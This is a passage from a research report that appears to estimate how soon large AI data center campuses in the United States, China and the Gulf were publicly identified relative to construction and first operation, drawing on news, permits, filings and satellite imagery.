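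BOOM's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that a flight on June 15 found 26 turbines, three of them new. The county granted a permit for 15 in July 2025, according to xAI's *Why we chose Memphis*. By then the chips had been running for at least ten months, so an analyst who relied on the permit would have been far too late and had the wrong turbine count.

### Colossus 2

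xAI announced its next expansion before it said where it would go. In December 2024 an executive told city leaders that the company would grow to a million chips, and in January McGowen told the council that he had no formal details of the location. For about three months outsiders knew that a huge expansion was coming but couldn't identify the site.

| Date | Event | Days after clearing began |
|---|---|---|
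| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing begins at Tulane Road, Memphis | 0 |
| March 7 | First news report, announcement and transfer of the deeds | 7 |
| July 18 | Local report that xAI has bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi | 140 |
| August 1 | Southaven's mayor confirms the purchase | 154 |
| August 22 | 119 cooling units in place at Tulane Road | 175 |
| September 16 | SemiAnalysis publishes its count | 200 |
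| October 19 | First cluster running, by Epoch AI's estimate | 233 |
| December 30 | Reports that xAI has bought a Southaven warehouse | 305 |
| June 15, 2026 | Computing equipment reaches 946 megawatts, by Epoch AI's estimate | 472 |

Hardiman's *Colossus* describes contractors felling pines in front of an empty warehouse on Tulane Road in late February, before the public knew what the building was for. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the clearing to February 28. *XAI building new data center in Whitehaven* (Surrett and Hardiman, 2025) reported the news at noon on March 7, a detection lag of seven days. The chamber made its announcement the same day.

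A search of public records is unlikely to explain this identification either. WREG reported that the deeds also changed hands on March 7, for almost $80 million, so they could not have revealed the buyer any sooner. The land was cleared before the transfer, though clearing usually comes afterward. An analyst who saw the pines come down would have had an empty warehouse near a gas power plant, which Hardiman calls a clue, but no owner's name.

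In *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), SemiAnalysis described the site as going "from zero to 200MW in six months", a period of 168 days from March 7 to August 22. The site already had a warehouse of a million square feet at the start, and the 200 megawatts are cooling capacity, estimated by counting 119 chillers. SemiAnalysis noted that a data center is ready some time before its chips are, and expected xAI to be training large models there early in 2026.

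On July 22, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying the address with about half a megawatt and was not powering the supercomputer. The supercomputer's electricity had to come from gas turbines across the state line. In an image from September 8, Epoch AI saw several turbines in place but not fully connected. On September 16, SemiAnalysis described seven as operating. Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October 19, when the turbines looked connected and the cooling matched the cluster size that SpaceX later gave in a securities filing. That date gives a build time of 233 days and a warning time of 226 days. If the chips started as soon as SemiAnalysis reported the turbines running, the warning time was 193 days.

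SemiAnalysis published its chiller count 25 days after the date of the count, and said that clients already had access to the underlying data. Those clients may have been following the build for months before the article came out.

The site kept growing after analysts identified it early on, so they had to keep monitoring it after the first cluster to know its full size. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment drew 239 megawatts in October 2025 and 946 by June 2026, nearly four times as much.

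### Southaven

Of xAI's Memphis sites, the Southaven power plant came closest to being detected from public records. On July 18, 2025, a local reporter using county records wrote in *xAI buys Southaven property* (Bakken, 2025) that a Wyoming company called MZX Tech had just bought a 114-acre former Duke Energy site. xAI's chief financial officer represented MZX Tech in the power line agreements. Trucks were already going in and out, and xAI's general manager had not discussed the site when asked. Southaven's mayor acknowledged the purchase two weeks later, in an August 1 blog post, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025).

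There were earlier signs. Hoodline (2025), summarizing the Memphis Commercial Appeal, dates some of the line agreements to late June. According to infrastructureresearch, a securities filing in May had disclosed the $555 million equipment loan for a joint venture between xAI and the turbine supplier Solaris, and listed an address in Southaven. The filing was a much better sign than the 2023 factory sale because it connected xAI to a place. A careful reader could have made a real prediction in May, but the newsletter names nobody who did.

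The warning before the turbines arrived was also only two weeks. Lawyers preparing to sue xAI allege that it began installing and running them on August 1, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams's summary of their notice. Mississippi exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, so again no air permit preceded them.

These turbines were harder to count than those in Memphis because black fabric covers the fence along the road, according to Scientific American, and the fleet kept growing. The lawyers' notice of February 2026 listed 27 turbines. When they filed suit in April they believed there were 33, but state regulators then confirmed 46, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Growth explains some of the gap, since Cleanview reports that 19 turbines arrived between March and May. Even so, the plaintiffs and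 their lawyers, who had a strong motive to count, had missed more than a quarter of the state's total.

xAI's third building in the area is a warehouse of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven, next to Colossus 2. The Information reported the purchase on December 30, 2025, citing property records and a person familiar with the deal, and Musk confirmed it in a post later that day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025). The buyer was MZX Tech again, so anyone who had read Bakken's story in July could have recognized the name on the deed.

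The detection lag can't be calculated because the date when conversion began is unknown. In January, Mississippi officials announced that the site would begin operations in February 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. If xAI kept to that schedule, the warning time was between 33 and 60 days. That is shorter than the best estimate for Colossus 1, even though reporters were by then closely watching the company's purchases.

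## How soon were the other large American campuses identified?

Outside Memphis, the public usually knew about the largest American campuses more than a year before they began operating. Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is an exception. Its first AI buildings were probably running 68 to 105 days after anyone publicly identified it, a lead time about as short as Colossus 1's. Most of the longer lead times came from companies announcing their own projects, so they are poor evidence of what analysts can find on their own.

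The table covers six campuses. Dates marked "Exact" come from dated statements by companies or publications. Dates marked "Images" fall between two satellite pictures, usually taken a few days apart. The estimates and projections are from Epoch AI.

| Campus | First permit or land record | Start of works | Identification | AI company named | Power connection | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
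| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 2021 (year only) | May 31, 2024 (images) | July 18, 2024 (exact) | OpenAI, September 4, 2024 (exact) | Substation built in 2022 (year only) | September 26, 2025 (estimate) |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Land bought by early 2024 | February 9, 2024 (images) | Unknown; by June 24, 2025 | Anthropic, by June 24, 2025 | Unknown | June 23, 2025 (estimate) |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Unknown | April 14, 2022, or June 1, 2025 for a newer part (images) | July 1–14, 2025 | Meta, July 1–14, 2025 | Unknown | September 20 to October 14, 2025 (estimates) |
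| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | July 2024 (month only) | December 20, 2024 (images) | December 4, 2024 (exact) | Meta, December 4, 2024 (exact) | December 1, 2026 (projected) | January 1, 2028 (projected) |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2023 (year only) | July 14, 2023 (images) | By May 2024 (month only) | Microsoft, probably 2023 | Unknown | April 16, 2026 (exact) |
| Crusoe Goodnight, Texas | August 2024 (month only) | May 19, 2025 (images) | By November 2025 (month only) | Google, November 2025 (month only) | Unknown | December 15, 2026 (projected) |

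### Stargate Abilene

A data center project was planned for the Abilene site about three years before OpenAI was publicly linked to it. Lancium, an energy technology company, had long been developing the site for cryptocurrency mining. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe confirms plans for 200MW AI data center in Texas* reports that the project was approved in 2021 as Project Artemis, a "renewable energy power data center campus" of about 800 acres. Local news readers could have known that a data center was coming, but not that it would hold AI chips, which Lancium probably didn't know either.

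Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the first land clearing to May 31, 2024. On July 18, Crusoe (2024), which builds data centers for AI companies, announced a 200-megawatt "AI data center" on Lancium's Abilene campus. The detection lag is therefore 48 days, the time between the first clearing and Crusoe's own press release.

Analysts did better with attribution. SemiAnalysis published *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report on OpenAI's plans, on September 4, 2024 (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). According to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), that report had called Abilene a gigawatt-scale training hub for OpenAI. If so, SemiAnalysis named the user 96 days after clearing began and more than four months before OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House. The report was for paying subscribers, though, and this account of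 it comes from SemiAnalysis itself.

The permit application for the gas power plant would not have revealed the site any sooner, because both dates Cleanview has published for it are later than Crusoe's press release. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates the application to five months before the Stargate announcement, or about August 2024, and says it was approved six days later. *Stargate Abilene* lists the application under January 2025.

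The power connection is a bad starting event here, because the site already had a 200-megawatt substation in 2022. Lancium's old project left Crusoe with the land and the substation, which must have saved time. An analyst who searched Texas for large new substations might have found the site two years early and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was for mining cryptocurrency.

Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025. Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase was live, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational by September 26. That gives a warning time of 435 days. But the first chips in a building start working before the whole building is operational. If Oracle switched on the first racks as they arrived, the warning time was 318 to 347 days.

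Epoch AI later overestimated how much of the campus was running. It counted four buildings as operational by April 2026, until a post by Oracle implied that only two, or 200 megawatts, were in use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) records the correction, which cut the site's estimated capacity from 0.6 to 0.3 gigawatts. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a satellite image from March. Epoch AI now estimates that they started on May 23, but Cleanview, citing a press release from Crusoe, reported that they still weren't online in June. Satellite images were therefore a poor guide to whether the chips were on, even at one of the most closely watched sites in the country.

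### Meta Prometheus

It is hard to say when Meta started building Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes a mix of ordinary data halls, leased buildings and weatherproof tents along a business park. Land clearing for the oldest two buildings that Epoch AI counts began on April 14, 2022, when Meta may have intended them for ordinary computing. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's earlier data, reports that the site began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. Epoch AI has since removed five older buildings from its count, which probably explains why its current data gives a later start date.

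SemiAnalysis seems to have been the first to identify Prometheus, Meta's cluster in Ohio. Its *Meta Superintelligence* described Meta as "quietly building" one of the world's largest AI training clusters there, and took the name Prometheus from sources inside Meta's infrastructure organization. One of the article's illustrations is dated July 1, 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the cluster in mid-July, and Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building Massive Gigawatt Data Centers* relied on SemiAnalysis for the cluster's location. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that month that it was in New Albany, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion-dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*.

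The detection lag was at least 1,174 days counting from 2022, and 30 to 43 days counting from June 1, 2025, when Meta began clearing a new area at the northern end of the park. The fairest starting point would be the switch to AI in early 2025, since there was no AI campus to find before then. That would give a lag of roughly four to six months. But nobody outside Meta can date the switch precisely, because a decision to put different chips in a half-built hall doesn't visibly change the site.

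None of this changes the warning time. Epoch AI's rule is that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets its roof, which gives September 20, 2025 for the first building. An image from October 14 shows another building that looked finished. Counting from the first half of July to those two dates, outsiders had 68 to 105 days of warning. The warning was this short even though Meta built more slowly than xAI, because Meta started with buildings that everyone already took for an ordinary Meta data center.

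Tents are quick to build, but so far they have not brought data halls into operation quickly. In the northern area, at least one tent had a roof within 135 days of land clearing, but Epoch AI expects the first of those tents to start operating only around November 30, 2026, 547 days after clearing, because the gas plant that will power them is late. By August the tents looked complete but had no electricity yet.

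Infrared drone footage taken by the company RAAD on August 31, 2026 showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in the southern group. About 69% of the neighboring gas plant's capacity was running, close to the two-thirds that four working tents out of six would need. Because the two measurements agree, they are much better evidence that the tents were operating than a finished roof would be.

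Another Meta cluster is more worrying for anyone who relies on satellite images. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, Meta once assembled 129,000 H100 chips within months by emptying five working data center buildings. That was more chips than Colossus 1 had at its start. A conversion like this needs no land clearing or new roof, and the site may already have enough power. Epoch AI, which runs one of the best public databases, had assumed that these were five of the buildings in New Albany. Its *Changelog* (2026) explains that it removed those buildings in April 2026 after an industry expert said they were the wrong ones.

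### Hyperion and Goodnight

Meta announced Hyperion before clearing any land. According to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*, the company had asked the utility Entergy about sites in January 2024, and Richland Parish approved financing terms in July without full public disclosure of Meta's involvement. Meta made the project, code-named Project Sucre, public on December 4. A state press release from that day, listed in *Hyperion (data center)*, called it an "Artificial Intelligence Optimized Data Center". Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) dates the clearing to December 20.

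The lag is −16 days, or between −142 and −172 days if the July vote made it clear to the public that a large data center was coming. Either way, the negative lag doesn't reflect analysts' skill, because Meta announced the project before any construction was visible from above. Those required to keep the project secret did so for most of a year.

A company that announces a campus may not announce everything it does there. Fortune (2026) found in February that Meta had quietly bought about 1,400 acres next to Hyperion's original 2,250.

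Many announced projects also fail to appear on schedule. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* reports that nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, were once announced as coming online in 2026. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts, now expects about 200 to do so, totaling around 10 gigawatts. Counting every announcement as a detection would make the average lag look short, but it would include many sites with nothing running on them.

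Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will start operating in January 2028, based on a Meta blog post, which would make the warning time 1,123 days. But two buildings already had roofs in April 2026, and the utility's new power stations are due to start service on December 1, 2026. If Meta started running some chips that day, the warning time would be 727 days.

Someone who had seen the Abilene blueprints could have recognized Goodnight, Crusoe's second large campus, as an AI campus about nine months before land clearing began. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* reports that Crusoe submitted tax abatement documents to Armstrong County in August 2024, with building designs that matched the Stargate project. Clearing began in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026).

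It is unclear whether anyone published the plans before Google, which announced only in November 2025 that it would build a data center in the county. The date of Aterio's report is unknown. The detection lag could be anywhere from −291 days, if someone published the plans as soon as the county received them, to 195 days, if nobody published them before Google. I see no good reason to pick a date in between.

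The campus also has several names, so a search for one could miss sources that use another. Goodnight is a nearby locality, the buildings are in the town of Claude, and a Texas construction database lists them as "Llano". Google's announcement used the county's name.

Trackers still describe Google's role at Goodnight differently. Google confirmed to Cleanview that it was working with Crusoe there, but Epoch AI's entry, updated in July 2026, lists Google's ownership of the chips as "speculative". Both can be right, because Google could be a partner in the campus without owning the chips.

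Here too, the air permit application came late. Crusoe filed it for its 933-megawatt gas plant in January 2026, eight months after clearing began. An analyst who waited for that application would have learned of the campus after Google's announcement.

### Fairwater and New Carlisle

Microsoft (2026) dates the start of Fairwater's construction to May 2024, when it announced the project, and says the first building was finished ahead of schedule about two years later. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) uses satellite images to date the land clearing for that building to July 14, 2023, ten months before the announcement.

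The public probably knew about a data center there in 2023. Oladimeji (2026) reports that Microsoft took over the land in 2023 after a plan for a Foxconn electronics factory failed. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* cites an article in The Verge about claims that Microsoft would build a data center on the site. The purpose changed in May 2024, when Microsoft presented a $3.3 billion investment as a way to promote AI.

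That announcement gives a lag of 292 to 322 days. Under the rule used for Madison County, where the first report didn't have to mention AI, 2023 would be the better choice here. The exact date is unknown, so 322 days is best treated as an upper limit.

New Carlisle is the worst documented of the six, because the date of its first public identification is missing. The New York Times article of June 24, 2025 sets an upper limit of 501 days after clearing, but that limit is nearly useless because someone very likely noticed an $11 billion construction site on Indiana farmland before 16 months had passed.

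Sources also disagree about when construction began. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates it from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Jain (2026), in *AWS Project Rainier, Indiana*, also gives September. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) reports that clearing began on February 9, 2024 and that the seven buildings were running on June 23, 2025, 500 days later. The seven-month figure probably leaves out the earthworks, which an analyst with satellite images would see first.

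### How long the builds took

Epoch AI's study of construction times is the closest source to a systematic record. It covers a subset of the largest American campuses, those with public confirmation or strong evidence that they host AI training, including projects by Amazon, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. Epoch AI dates the start of construction, first operation, and the point at which the whole facility can draw one gigawatt, and it measures the time between successive milestones.

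When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it reported that campuses took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Its headline figure for some campuses was "2 years or less" (Epoch AI, 2025). GlobeSt misleadingly described the same range as the time from construction to operation, but a campus can run for a year before it reaches a gigawatt.

Using the dates in Epoch AI's site entries, first operation came after 483 days at Abilene, 500 at New Carlisle and 1,007 at Fairwater.

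The gigawatt results were also forecasts, since none of the campuses had reached one gigawatt when Epoch AI published the range. The lower end of the range was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. A year later, some of these forecasts can be checked.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW, November 2025 | Latest evidence | Days from clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 773 |
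| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 | At most 472 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | — |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 884 |

These dates are partly inferred, because Epoch AI's entries give the power of the computing equipment, and its usual assumptions add roughly 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads. Cleanview's separate analysis of satellite images also dates New Carlisle's crossing of the threshold to March 2026. At Abilene, six buildings at Epoch AI's figure of 147 megawatts each total 882 megawatts, so the campus needs a seventh building to cross the threshold.

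New Carlisle was about two months late, Abilene about four, and Prometheus will be at least seven. The two campuses that started on open land and have a usable date both took more than two years to reach a gigawatt. That gives analysts time to detect a site before it is complete, but it helps less if the first few buildings matter most.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 15 months almost certainly describes one campus, Abilene. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, and those three companies are partners at Abilene. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* applied the figure to "other large-scale training clusters" in general.

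Even for that one campus, the build time depends on when the count starts. Epoch AI's dates give almost 16 months from land clearing to operation. Cleanview gives 12 months, counting from the start of vertical construction in September 2024. xAI's six months began with a warehouse already standing.

### The lags compared

| Campus | Detection lag (days) | Build time (days) | Warning time (days) |
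|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 48 | 483 | 435 |
| New Carlisle | Unknown, at most 501 | 500 | Unknown, at least −1 |
| Prometheus, from 2022 | 1,174 to 1,187 | 1,255 to 1,279 | 68 to 105 |
| Hyperion | −16 | 1,107 (projected) | 1,123 (projected) |
| Fairwater | At most 322 | 1,007 | At least 685 |
| Goodnight | At most 195 | 575 (projected) | At least 380 (projected) |

Without New Carlisle, the lags range from −16 to 1,187 days, with a median of at most 195. Measuring Prometheus's lag from June 2025 instead of April 2022, which would also be reasonable, cuts the median to at most 48 days. The median is of little use because it depends so heavily on the start date chosen for one site.

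The median warning time is steadier, at 435 days or more. Including New Carlisle at its worst possible value, −1 day, would lower the median only to about 408 days. Counting Abilene from its first racks would lower it by a similar amount.

Five campuses are still very few. If they were a random sample, the range from the shortest warning time to the longest would contain the true median about 94% of the time, because the chance that all five fall on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. That range is 68 to 1,123 days (about ten weeks to three years). None of the five began running before someone identified it, but that is only weak evidence that this rarely happens. Even if 45% of all campuses began running before anyone identified them, a random sample of five would include none of those about one time in 20.

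The campuses in the table are among the largest and best known in the United States, and the table can't include any that nobody has found, so they aren't a random sample. Most of the identification dates come from company statements. Prometheus is the only campus that analysts clearly made public before its owner, Meta, announced it, and they had help from people inside the company.

No published study appears to have measured this lag across sites. Epoch AI and SynMax measure how long construction takes, but calculating the lag also requires finding the first public report of each campus. For New Carlisle, Fairwater and Goodnight, that probably means going through local newspapers and the minutes of county meetings.

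## How soon are sites identified where few records are public?

In China and the Gulf, there are seldom county minutes or permit files to search, but outsiders learned of the four campuses whose construction start can be dated about as early as they did in the United States. They knew of three within weeks of the start, and of the fourth after perhaps five and a half months. The owner or a local government announced all four projects, so these dates are weak evidence of how soon anyone would find an unannounced campus.

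### Ajman

On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced its Ajman campus as a 100-megawatt, "AI-optimized" data center with 20 halls of five megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists found two fenced yards in an image from May 3. The image also shows vehicles, building materials and some white storage units.

That image was taken 165 days before the announcement, but nobody looking at it in May could have known that a data center was coming. A housing development was going up just east of the site, and contractors' yards would have looked normal beside it. The study could connect the yards to a data center only because Khazna had since announced where it was building one. The 165 days are therefore an estimate of the detection lag, not evidence that satellites could have given five months' notice.

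The figure is only a rough estimate of the lag. The yards may have been there before May 3, which would make the lag longer. If they belonged to the housing project instead, the first firm evidence of construction is the disturbed soil in the October 14 image, and the lag could be a single day. A sharper image from November showed that the soil was the start of a paved road.

Satellite images were much more useful once people knew what the site was. In April 2025, Khazna claimed that the steel was finished, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been. Khazna's first schedule, with operation in the third quarter of 2025, implied a warning time of 259 to 350 days. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* now gives December 2026 for Ajman, which would make the warning time 777 to 807 days. Anyone who had planned around the company's date would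 then have over a year more than they expected.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi became public before work on it began. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) dates the announcement to May 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to June 9. The lag is between −39 and −9 days, depending on the exact announcement date.

Epoch AI expects the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, to be running on December 1, 2026. That would give a warning time of 549 to 579 days. But the forecast relies on old evidence. Although Epoch AI updated the entry on November 23, 2026, the only high-resolution image it lists is from a year earlier, when both buildings were partly built.

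Most of what has become public since then comes from people with a stake in the project. The contractor ALEC Holdings told the Dubai stock exchange that the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that the first advanced AI chips had reached the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). Three months later, a Khazna executive promised to hand over capacity by the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). If no chips were running by then, the warning time is at least 439 days. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest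 test yet* (2026) still described the progress of the first phase as unclear.

War has made data centers in the Gulf harder to track. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. Data Center Map, the commercial directory that published *Stargate UAE*, now shows addresses and coordinates in some countries of the region only to subscribers. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the larger campus around Stargate into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Underground halls would hide the rows of racks and the roofs that analysts use to track construction. But each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and at least some of that equipment has to be above ground.

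### Three campuses in northern China

Construction of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, began with an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the land clearing to October 8, 2023, right after the ceremony. Globaïa (2026), which republished Epoch AI's data in September, keeps the link to a report of the ceremony on the website of Xinhua, the state news agency. The report's URL contains the same date. If the ceremony counts as the identification, the lag is about zero.

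The first building was running by June 11, 2025, when a satellite image showed colored smears on its cooling towers. Epoch AI took these as a sign that the fans were turning, because satellite cameras record different colors a moment apart and moving objects smear. The building had looked complete on February 24, so its chips could have started up to 107 days earlier. The warning time was therefore between 505 and 612 days.

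This assumes that a ceremony for a large data center is enough, even if nobody there mentioned AI. An analyst who waited for AI-scale cooling equipment to appear on a finished building would have had to wait until about February 2025, leaving at most 107 days of warning. She would also have had to pick the right buildings, because Huawei cleared three zones at the same time and one still lacks the cooling that AI chips need.

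Horinger also provides a rare test of how well outsiders can tell when a data center in China began operating. In September 2026, Epoch AI assumed that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete. By November, it had looked for moving fans, water vapor and parked cars, and had revised all four dates.

| Horinger building | September's date | November's date | Change (days) |
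|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 1, 2025 | June 11, 2025 | 10 |
| 4 | July 1, 2025 | May 12, 2026 | 315 |
| 5 | July 1, 2026 | August 18, 2026 | 48 |
| 2 | February 1, 2026 | December 22, 2026 (projected) | 324 |

Every revision moved the date later. A March 2026 image of Building 4 showed a crane still over the roof and no vapor above the cooling towers, while Building 1's towers were steaming. Under the three-month rule, Building 4 had already been running for eight months by then.

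The operating date for the Chinese data center company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, still comes from the same rule. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates both the start of clearing and VNET's announcement of a signing ceremony with the city government to late March 2024, probably within a week of each other. Epoch AI estimates that the first building began operating on July 1, 2025, three months after its structure was complete, which gives a warning time of 463 days. The warning time would be as short as 372 days if the chips started as soon as the structure was complete, and 778 days if the building was as late as Huawei's Building 4.

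Outside analysts have not established who uses the VNET campus. In October 2026, more than two and a half years after the ceremony, Epoch AI still listed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips.

Too few records are public to calculate a detection lag for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, Hebei province. Alibaba opened a large facility in the county in 2016, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, so the public knew about data centers there long before the current construction. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* dates new groundwork to May 1, 2024. Globaïa's copy of the data starts 83 days later, with the installation of the first new chillers on existing buildings. As with Meta's Prometheus, the event to detect is a decision to put AI chips in a known data center, and no public source dates that decision or the first report of it. Epoch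 AI had listed the site by July 2026, about 300 days after the first three buildings looked ready to run, but someone may well have identified it earlier.

The Zhangbei entry relies on only two high-resolution images. One, from December 2025, shows snow in the fan openings of some new chillers. Those chillers were probably off, because their warm exhaust would have melted the snow.

| Campus | Detection lag (days) | Warning time (days) | Main source of error |
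|---|---|---|---|
| Ajman | 1 to 165, or more | 777 to 807 (projected) | Whose yards the May image shows |
| Stargate UAE | −39 to −9 | 549 to 579 (projected) | No recent public image |
| Huawei Horinger | About 0 | 505 to 612 | Whether the ceremony counts |
| VNET Ulanqab | About 0, within a week | 463 (372 to 778) | Assumed time to install the chips |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Unknown | Unknown | Known site, undated switch to AI |

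### What takes the place of permits

 

Epoch AI warns that without permits it knows less about a site's future plans, especially before construction starts. In China and the Gulf, analysts have to rely on other documents, which are mainly meant to attract investment and bidders or to show higher officials that a project is progressing.

Investment approvals and tenders are the closest substitute. Bloomberg used them and company disclosures to investigate data centers planned for China's western deserts, and published its findings on July 9, 2025. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports about 30 sites, and Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports 39. Bloomberg also confirmed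 that one site, outside Yiwu in Xinjiang, was under construction.

Bloomberg's report is the best example here of outsiders finding sites through documents instead of a launch event. It came 190 to 281 days after the approvals, which date from the fourth quarter of 2024. That range is an upper limit on the time to first detection, because local media may have covered the projects earlier. The lag from the start of works can't be calculated, since no public source gives the date when clearing began at Yiwu. The warning time is also unknown. According to The Decoder, the project documents don't explain how the builders would get the chips, so a finished hall might have stood empty.

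Company filings can help even when the owner says nothing, because a listed contractor has to inform its own shareholders, as ALEC did with its statement about Stargate UAE. Other records come too late to warn of a site. At Horinger, the local government announced in September 2026 that Building 2 had completed its "completion acceptance filing". Epoch AI used this to estimate when the building would start operating, almost three years after the land clearing.

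Public records sometimes name only the city where a data center will be built. Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab* lists a one-gigawatt campus that the AI company DeepSeek is planning, with partial operation by the end of 2027 or early 2028, but gives no location more precise than Ulanqab. Finding a data center under construction in the city would not show that it was DeepSeek's, because many are being built there. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes a cluster of data center construction sites at a single intersection, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) names Alibaba, Huawei and Apple among the companies that have built in Ulanqab. Nobody has publicly tied DeepSeek's project to a particular site, so it doesn't yet count as identified and its detection lag can't be measured.

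A government that wanted to hide a campus could remove much of this evidence by skipping the ceremony, keeping the approvals private and hiring contractors without a public tender. The lags at Horinger and Ulanqab were short because local governments were eager to advertise the sites, and a treaty that limited AI development would give them a reason to stop advertising.

### Unfamiliar buildings

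Analysts learned to recognize AI data centers mostly from American examples, and some features look different abroad. The clearest example is the substation, which owners in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may put indoors to control the temperature. The Federation of American Scientists adds that some substations are indoors to reduce noise, or because they use compact switchgear insulated with gas. From above, an indoor substation looks like any other building with a plain roof, so Epoch AI's researchers look for the cables, which still have to come out of the building.

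Analysts can also misread neighboring buildings. At Ajman, a power station northwest of the site has a white, rectangular roof much like a data hall's. An analyst without a tip could have mistaken it for a data hall, or assumed it was built to supply the data center. Chillers and fans also vary between countries, so a method of counting cooling units that works in Texas may not work in Hebei.

None of these cases shows how many days an unfamiliar design delays identification, because each campus had already been named by the time its equipment arrived. The delay would matter at an unannounced campus, where an analyst would have only the buildings as evidence.

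## Could satellite search find an unannounced site sooner?

A satellite would probably photograph an unannounced campus within days of the first land clearing, but an analyst with only images usually couldn't tell that it was an AI data center until a few months before its chips started running. Nobody appears to have published a test of how quickly a satellite search finds new AI campuses, so the best evidence is the timing of the images and the results of programs that search for other kinds of construction.

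### How often the images arrive

By Epoch AI's count, a free satellite image at ten-meter resolution arrives about every three days. The average gap between usable images is six days if half are too cloudy, and 15 days if four in five are. Because cloudy days tend to come together, some gaps will be much longer. Radar satellites can see through clouds, but the Federation of American Scientists lists their use on data centers as a subject for further research.

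A two-week delay hardly matters for a campus that takes more than a year to build, and land clearing often shows up well in satellite images. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 images to measure how green each site was over time. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break in greenness when construction began, but only 14 lost a substantial amount of vegetation, so a search for vegetation loss would miss some campuses. Janosov also knew where the data centers were, so the study doesn't show how many other building sites would have looked the same.

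Ten-meter images reveal little else, since a typical backup generator is smaller than one pixel. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying a data center's equipment, and less than 30 centimeters for the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Free images that sharp are sporadic and often old. New ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing all of Indiana once would cost about $1.4 million, and doing so every week would cost more than $70 million a year, before any bulk discount.

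Watching a known address is much easier than searching for an unknown one. The satellite company BlackSky can photograph a place up to 15 times a day, according to *Smartflow*, a 2025 paper by McVicar, Avant and colleagues, who work there. An analyst without an address has to start with free images and buy sharper ones only for places that look promising.

### When a cleared field becomes recognizable

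Sharper images usually help only once the cooling units, generators and substation are in place. The table shows how late that is at three campuses, with all figures in days. The first three columns count from the start of site clearing.

| Campus | Publicly identified | Cooling equipment visible in an image | First operation | Warning from the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Madison County | 113 | 526 | 630 | 104 |
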